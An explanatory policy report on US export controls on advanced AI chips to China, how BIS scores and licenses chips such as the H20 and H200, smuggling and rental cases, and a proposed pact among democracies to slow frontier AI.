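# Compute export controls on China and the proposed AI pact among democracies

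## The chips, the models and the two proposals

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. The broad controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its latest rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent the chips in other countries. A proposal for an agreement among democracies has also gained supporters. Its members would adopt common rules for AI, share chips and chipmaking machines with each other, and later try to bring China into the agreement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for combining the controls with such an agreement in a series of essays in 2026. Much of the restriction is already American policy, but the agreement is still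 only a proposal.

### Why AI takes so many chips

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next fragment of text, or token. To train a model, developers start with random parameters. They run text through the model, measure the error in each prediction, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this for trillions of tokens. In later stages of training, they reward the model for solving problems and finishing tasks. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

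As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take some 9,500 years to train it. With 38,000 such chips, training would take three months, provided the chips were close enough together to exchange results constantly.

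Running a finished model is called inference. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which is trivial compared with training, but the total grows with the number of users. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes a podcast on AI risk. So a company short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving the users of its current one.

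Research competes for the same chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, emphasizes this, arguing that better training methods come from experiments, that experiments use processing power (compute), and that a lead in compute therefore becomes a lead in methods. The argument is plausible, but the controls are only part of the reason Chinese developers have less compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names limited capital as the other part.

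### Who makes the chips

A government has few ways to slow a rival's AI. Methods spread through published papers, researchers change employers, and text is easy to copy. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, and inspectors can count them. They also depend on very few suppliers.

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own, but all three companies rely on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that use it. China has never been able to buy one because the American and Dutch governments have blocked the sales since 2019, as 80,000 Hours recounts. Chinese factories use an older generation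 of machines to make decent chips, but they make fewer of them and the chips are less advanced.

Memory is the other bottleneck. A processor can calculate only as fast as data reach it, so each AI chip sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three firms supply this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American controls focused mainly on processors until December 2024, when BIS extended them to memory, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, found Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

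Most of these firms are not American, but the United States restricts what they can sell through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad, even if they contain no American parts, when the maker used American software, technology or equipment. The December 2024 version extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip. Because BIS also tells exporters to presume that every such machine contains one, Mondaq concludes that the rule reaches virtually every chipmaking tool in the world. The Cairo Review's critical article *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the whole system unilateral and extraterritorial, and the second term accurately describes how the rule works.

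### Licences, lists and copied models

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer or country. BIS decides case by case whether to grant one for the items it controls. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could lawfully rent them in another country (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

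The Entity List is a BIS register of foreign companies and institutions that nobody may supply with specified goods without a BIS licence. In December 2024 BIS added 140 names, most of them Chinese, for their part in making advanced chips or chipmaking equipment or for supporting China's programme of joining civilian and military technology, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. Listed companies could still buy through subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended that extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), which shows that Washington does trade these controls away when it wants something else.

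Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Its model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities for a fraction of the cost.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models this way, though Anthropic says they are starting to withhold them. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the developer's safeguards.

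### The two proposals, and why their advocates join them

Under the proposed restriction, the United States and its allies would stop China from buying, smuggling or renting advanced AI chips. They would also withhold the machines and memory China needs to make its own chips, and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models.

The pact is a looser idea. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposed a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules and a common supply chain. It would open in stages to countries that meet its standards, and ideally, in the end, to the whole world. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Outside inspectors would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and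 democratic governments would then seek terms with authoritarian ones.

One could support either proposal without the other, but they are connected because the size of a lead limits how much the leader can slow down and still stay ahead. Suppose one side is six months ahead and slows down while the follower keeps its speed. The leader can then reach any given level of capability up to six months later than it otherwise would have and still get there first. If the delay is any longer, it arrives second, even if it slowed down gradually.

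80,000 Hours puts the American lead at roughly six months, which is too short for the "extra year or two" of safety work Amodei hopes for. Anthropic claims that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough. The restrictions therefore come before the slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei also treats the lead as the limit, because Chinese projects would pass American companies that slowed by more than that.

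The arithmetic assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, a slower American frontier slows them too, and the lead allows a delay longer than its length in months. It would therefore help to know how much they rely on copying before deciding how much American developers can slow down.

Amodei's scheme also uses the supply chain to encourage countries to join and accept its rules. Members would share chips and machines freely with each other and withhold them from everyone else. This incentive works only if outsiders can't get access to the hardware another way, because a government gains little by signing if its companies can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country.

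The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the same connection as Amodei. Its report recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the report also recommends extending the American lead to gain time and negotiating leverage.

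Under these policies, China is asked to cooperate on safety while being denied the means to compete. Anthropic sees no contradiction and believes talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. But a government that sees the controls as an attempt to hold its country back has good reason to distrust safety proposals from the same source, and to spend whatever it takes on its own supply chain.

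The autumn of 2026 was a small test of whether new chip restrictions would end talks with China on AI. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The BIS rule came out in November, days before their next summit and while a first AI dialogue was being prepared, and Beijing threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The summit still went ahead on warm terms, and the Chinese account of it promised more cooperation on AI (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The talks therefore survived the new restrictions, but China gives up very little by promising to cooperate and would give up much more by accepting limits on what it may build.

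### Who wants what

The American administration wants to stay ahead in AI while selling chips to China. Trump opposes slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark cited by Kumari. In January 2026 his government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, and in November it issued the rule against renting. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule, although the Commerce Department is responsible for such rules. VOA reports that administration officials disagree over how to treat Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for suspected chip smuggling.

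Congress is more united and stricter. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes three bills backed by members of both parties: the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress oversight of chip exports; and the Match Act, which would make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of passing.

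Nvidia wants the Chinese market, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that sales there keep Chinese developers on American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman supports the industry's case with a precedent, writing that foreign manufacturers learned to build satellites without American parts when Congress put satellites under arms-export rules in 1998. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though Eastland notes that it took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

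American AI companies have an interest in keeping the export controls, because they cannot get enough chips and those that do not go to China usually go to American customers. OpenAI and Google have joined Anthropic in condemning distillation. Interests in the cloud business are more mixed, since Oracle, an American company, rents top chips to China's Tencent.

Much of the case for the combined strategy comes from publications by Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese firms it wants the government to restrict. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that in February 2026 the company accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. Chinese models also undercut American ones on price. Kumari cites data in which several of them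 handle about 75% of the engineering tasks in one sample at around a fifth of the cost. Tighter controls would help Anthropic commercially whether or not they made anyone safer, so its estimates of what the controls achieve come from an interested party, though its arguments may still be right.

Allied countries could lose sales under the Match Act, which targets business like ASML's sales to China. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Allies also run a risk by depending on Washington. In mid-2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, an episode covered in CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. A pact that promised reliable access would be worth something to allied governments if they believed the promise.

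Beijing wants the controls to stop. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes its Foreign Ministry calling the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Beijing also wants to rely less on American chips. When Washington approved the H200, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chipmakers. China also has ways to respond to the controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept supplying the United States with critical minerals.

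## Deciding which chips and chipmaking machines to withhold

BIS sets numerical limits for AI chips, and sellers need a licence to export any chip that exceeds them. It does not list chips by product name, because a manufacturer could sell the same chip under a new name. BIS has changed the limits repeatedly since 2022, and Nvidia has twice responded by designing chips that fall just below them.

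### How BIS scores a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Most AI chips can work at several lengths, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest score. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, so a typical chip scores about the same at 8 bits as at 16.

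The legal formula is TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so their published speeds already include the factor of two. They also advertise doubled speeds for data in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, but these don't count towards TPP.

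Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap older silicon. The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only about 3,960, but a customer could connect four of them and recover most of the original computing power. Each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.4 and a density limit would cover it.

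Since October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if the chip's TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. BIS also restricts weaker chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market on the same 814 mm² of silicon as the H100, with most of the processing power disabled. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. Its performance density, or TPP per mm², is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, just below the limit of 3.2.

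The H200 has the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. Neither measure accounts for memory, so the two chips score the same. Their TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit.

The table also gives memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licensing of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

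| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 limits | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Over | Under |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Under | Under |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Over | Under |

### The limits and the chips built to pass them

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS evidently chose the limits to cover it.

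The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted the links between chips because chips that train a large model together sit idle much of the time if the links are slow. Limiting the links could hinder large clusters without affecting many smaller uses. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had tried to focus on key technologies without interfering unduly with trade.

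But a chip had to fall below only one of the two limits to avoid the controls. Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 GB/s, kept the processing power unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 could calculate as fast as an H100, and developers could make up for some of the lost link speed by training models in ways that required chips to exchange less data.

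In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and adopted the limits on TPP and density, which the A800 and H800 both exceed. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule was too complex for all but a few specialists to understand. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculation. It also applied the licence requirement to companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate, so that they could not order through an office in another country.

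Nvidia then built the H20. Because BIS no longer limited the links, Nvidia could give it the full 900 GB/s of the H100, along with faster memory. This made it useful for running models. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 40 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 40 gigabytes. The H20 reads that in 10 milliseconds and needs only about 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The H100 needs 12 milliseconds for the reading alone. So the H20 produces text faster for a single user, although its TPP is about 15% of the H100's.

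Operators usually serve many users at once, so a chip can read the model's parameters once for all of them, and the H100's greater processing power then matters more. Still, the H20 was much better at inference than its total processing performance (TPP) score suggests, and buyers who wanted to train models could connect several. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes about seven H20s, which requires more silicon and electricity.

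### Memory and chipmaking machines

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added memory itself to the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A stack of high-bandwidth memory needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The limit applies to memory sold separately. If the memory is already packaged with a processor in a finished chip, BIS goes by the processor's classification. So the rule kept memory from Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, but anyone who could buy an H20 still got the memory in it.

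Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect than controls on chips, but the effect lasts longer. A company may replace an AI chip after a few years, while a lithography machine can produce chips for well over a decade. Deciding which machines to withhold is harder, however, because many can make both the older chips used in cars and the advanced ones used in data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chipmaking equipment according to both the type of machine and the factory that will use it. Its rules define three kinds of advanced chip: processors made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with three-dimensional transistors; dense working memory; and storage memory with at least 128 layers. A supplier needs a licence for many otherwise ordinary items if it knows they will go to a Chinese factory producing one of these. The bureau's *Implementation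 of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required Americans to get a licence before supporting such production in China. The rules are more lenient for less advanced factories. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception in the December 2024 rule that lets these factories keep receiving limited exports under strict conditions.

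A control based on the factory depends on knowing what the factory makes, but its owner can change production after the machines arrive. Buyers can also stockpile before a rule takes effect. When companies asked BIS for longer notice of new rules, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile components for future supercomputers. BIS chose to act quickly and accepted that this would cause more confusion among exporters.

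The Match Act would tighten these controls. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with key allies, and the administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign suppliers itself. An earlier draft would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current text would let them do so with American permission. The change matters because advanced machines need regular maintenance, and withholding it is one of the few ways to reduce the output of machines already delivered.

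Chinese companies can also design a chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. The factory receives a layout rather than a TPP score, and a customer who wants a forbidden chip has reason to understate its performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore had manufacturers presume that an advanced processor exceeds the limits unless a trusted party shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule made that presumption harder to overcome for Chinese designs, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

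### From the H20 ban to the H200 licences

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter left the published limits unchanged, but it also covered other chips with similar memory or link speeds, which TPP does not measure. In July the government reversed itself, and in August Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

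In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, with the government taking 25%. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the government would collect its share as a 25% import duty when the chips, made by TSMC, come to the United States for inspection. The seller would then export them to China. The chips probably take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

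Under that rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS decides each application individually instead of presuming that it will refuse. The rule covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, if they were already on sale in the United States. This condition should prevent a repeat of the H20, because a new Nvidia chip designed to fall just below 21,000 TPP would not qualify. BIS again appears to have set the limit to fit an existing product, since the MI325X scores about 20,900.

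The seller must certify that exports will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. For each chip model, the total processing performance (TPP) exported to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the model's launch. For example, if the seller had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export at most 500,000 to China. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are what the seller claims.

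The seller also has to certify that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list the intended remote users from China and several other countries. Laboratory tests can measure a chip's speed but not how a buyer will use it, so the seller relies largely on information from the Chinese buyer, who knows which answers will secure a licence.

BIS also has wide discretion over which applications to approve. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally confidential licensing records. According to these records, BIS approved the export of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips between December 2025 and May 2026,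 about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to export (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

Very few of these chips reached China in the first half of the year, largely because Beijing didn't want them there. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that in January, Chinese officials told some companies they would allow H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Officials had also considered making companies buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. By May, ten companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The chips pass through the United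 States, which allows Washington to collect its 25%. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that this route made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities, which gave Beijing another reason to refuse the chips.

On 14 July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The following month Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, deciding on imports case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

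Sales rose after that and then stopped. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue from China in the quarter to 25 October came from H200s and related chips, and on 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, and the closest thing to a reason in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) is a remark by the chair of Nvidia's board that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

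It is unclear how many chips China received. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. The larger number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia had probably not counted most of those chips as sales that quarter, or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

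### What sellers may export in December 2026

American companies can sell China chips below the 2023 limits without a licence, unless the buyer or its purpose is restricted or BIS has told the company that it needs one, as it did with the H20. They can apply for a licence under the January conditions to sell chips up to the level of the H200 and MI325X. BIS will normally refuse licences for anything stronger, which rules out Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which scores about 36,000. BIS will also normally refuse to let Chinese companies receive controlled chips outside China, or to let anyone send them to China from a third country. Nvidia is not shipping any H200s to China, so the permission to sell them makes little difference for now.

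The two American policies are hard to reconcile. Under the November 2026 rule, an overseas data centre needs a licence to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of advanced computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Yet one of the approvals for 75,000 H200s would let a company own about a hundred times as much inside China, where American officials are less likely to see how it uses them.

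The AI Overwatch Act would put part of this policy into law. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, just after Trump's decision on the H200, and his committee approved it the following month. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that it was added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July. As of early December, Congress had not yet passed the final bill.

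The act would give Congress more oversight and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland says it also contains provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions of this kind, although Trump had not endorsed the act.

Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the block would change little at first and would mainly make a reversal harder. BIS opened the way for the H200 with a rule that took effect the day it was published, without seeking comments first. If the act becomes law around the new year, the administration could not do the same for Blackwell until at least mid-2028.

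### The case for selling weaker chips

Nvidia and the administration argue that selling older chips brings in money and keeps China dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang estimates that China's AI chip market could reach about $50 billion in the coming years (The Straits Times, *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*). Trump said the H200 policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

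The financial argument looks weak at the moment. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales were about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue in that quarter, and the company was growing quickly without them. It can also sell most of what its suppliers produce. If it makes a chip for China with factory capacity that could have made one for an American customer, the United States gains little revenue and loses computing power. BIS recognized this when it required sellers to certify that exports would not take capacity from American customers.

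A more serious argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Engineers write AI software for a particular kind of chip, and rewriting it for another kind takes time. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, and Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its next design. The former congressman writing in Townhall adds that customers who have invested in a competing system are hard to win back. According to Tom's Hardware, officials came to think that selling H200s while withholding newer chips could slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

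Beijing seems to agree that this could happen, since it restricted purchases of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers. The restriction is good evidence that Huang is right about how imports affect Chinese chipmakers, but it is also a strong reason to doubt that the policy will work. Beijing can admit American chips when its companies badly need them and block them when they threaten Huawei, which would give China computing power without making it dependent.

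The policy also has conflicting requirements. To keep Chinese developers on American technology, Nvidia would have to sell them enough good chips that they didn't need alternatives, but protecting the American lead would require selling them few chips or poor ones. Sales limited enough to protect that lead probably won't do much to keep Chinese developers dependent.

Opponents also question whether China can replace the chips soon. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) describes a fact sheet in which Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cited China's own admission that it cannot beat the United States in AI without better chips. Democrats in Congress argued that H200 sales would help China's military and economy. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,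 found it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips BIS approved were for companies on the Pentagon's list.

### A fixed limit, a moving limit or a ban

A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve. The limit BIS chose in 2022, 4,800 TPP, was about 30% of the H100's score and is about 13% of the B200's. Chinese companies that can import only chips below it fall further behind with each generation. This would suit Amodei's plan, which needs a wide lead for only a few years. But Chinese factories may eventually make chips well above the limit. Importing weaker chips would then give China more chips without improving its best ones, and the only reason to block those imports would be to limit how many chips China has.

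A limit that rises as the best chips improve keeps the permitted chips some distance behind them. The decision to sell the H200 and withhold Blackwell follows this reasoning, and Kessler defended it by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip when BIS approved it. But the 21,000 limit does not move automatically, so Nvidia can lobby and Beijing can bargain over each adjustment.

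A moving limit that keeps a steady gap may be enough if the United States only wants to stay ahead of China. But if it wants to prevent China from training models with a particular dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons, the absolute amount of computing power matters, and a limit that keeps rising will eventually let China train them.

An 18-month gap in chips also doesn't guarantee an 18-month gap in models, because a company can make up for older chips by using more of them. A developer with 75,000 H200s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could supply the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training a trillion-parameter model in about six and a half weeks. Rules that limit chip quality therefore need to limit quantity too. The January rule caps quantity, but it bases the cap on how many chips Americans have bought. A cap based on what China could train with the chips would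 fit the purpose better.

The third option is to stop selling China AI chips altogether. Lawfare reports that some critics consider this the only sensible policy. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a military model, and the seller has no reliable way to find out which. A ban would remove the need to judge thousands of buyers and their promises. It would also end whatever dependence China still has on American chips and leave Washington with less to offer in a negotiation.

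Even a ban would need a limit, because graphics cards for video games do the same arithmetic as AI chips. BIS now largely exempts chips below 4,800 TPP if their makers don't design or market them for data centres. Congress could lower that limit, but designers would still have a reason to build chips just below it.

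## Stopping chips that reach China by smuggling or rental

Limits on what sellers may ship to China leave two indirect routes open. Someone can buy chips in another country and send them on to China without a licence, which export officials call diversion. Or a Chinese company can use chips that stay abroad, usually by renting time on them over a network. Smuggling has been illegal since the controls began, but until November 2026 much of the industry treated rental as lawful. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that companies that could rent the chips had little reason to smuggle them. Restricting rental therefore probably makes smuggling more attractive.

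### The scale of smuggling

Every estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China rests on indirect evidence. A 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

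The range is wide enough to affect whether smuggled chips could train a large model quickly. If the chips were all H100s in one place, 140,000 could supply the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP needed to train a trillion-parameter model in about 25 days, while 10,000 would need most of a year. Smuggled chips tend to go to many buyers in smaller lots, so few buyers could attempt a training run that large.

Drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. At a hypothetical $60,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that is about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 over a year at the same rate. This is a minimum because it leaves out deals the reporters could not trace. The estimate fits the range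 in the 2025 study but doesn't confirm the median.

Court cases since May 2025 make it hard to maintain Jensen Huang's claim that month that there was no evidence of chip diversion. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent about 400 A100s to China through other countries. Singapore had already charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they misled suppliers about who would use the servers they bought.

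The largest case is still an allegation. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers, including one of its founders. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that many of these went on to China, and that dummy machines replaced them during inspections. They did not charge Supermicro. If half of the servers by value reached China, at $60,000 per chip, this scheme moved about 20,000 chips, which would make the study's lowest figures look implausible.

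The Megaspeed case is less clear. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company split off from a Chinese games company, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. The Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls, and the Singapore police were investigating it separately. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no diversion.

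The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Huang resigned from Nvidia days before the November rule, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. According to the same report, the US government wants to put the company on a restricted list. These second-hand allegations don't establish that Megaspeed, Nvidia or Huang broke the law. Megaspeed also rents out computing power, so Chinese customers could have used its chips remotely. To prove a violation, investigators would have to show that the chips went to China or that renting them out was already illegal.

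### Customer checks, inspections and informants

BIS relies first on sellers to check their buyers. According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, BIS gave sellers a checklist in May 2025 with 11 warning signs and seven steps, which include finding out who owns the buyer, looking for residential delivery addresses and examining whether the data centre could hold the equipment. These checks catch careless buyers but work less well against a buyer with a real data centre and a plausible business, and a seller that investigates too closely loses the sale.

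Inspectors can visit the data centre and compare serial numbers, but BIS has few inspectors. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Even an honest inspection shows only where the chips are on that day, and if the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, inspectors sometimes counted machines other than those on the invoice.

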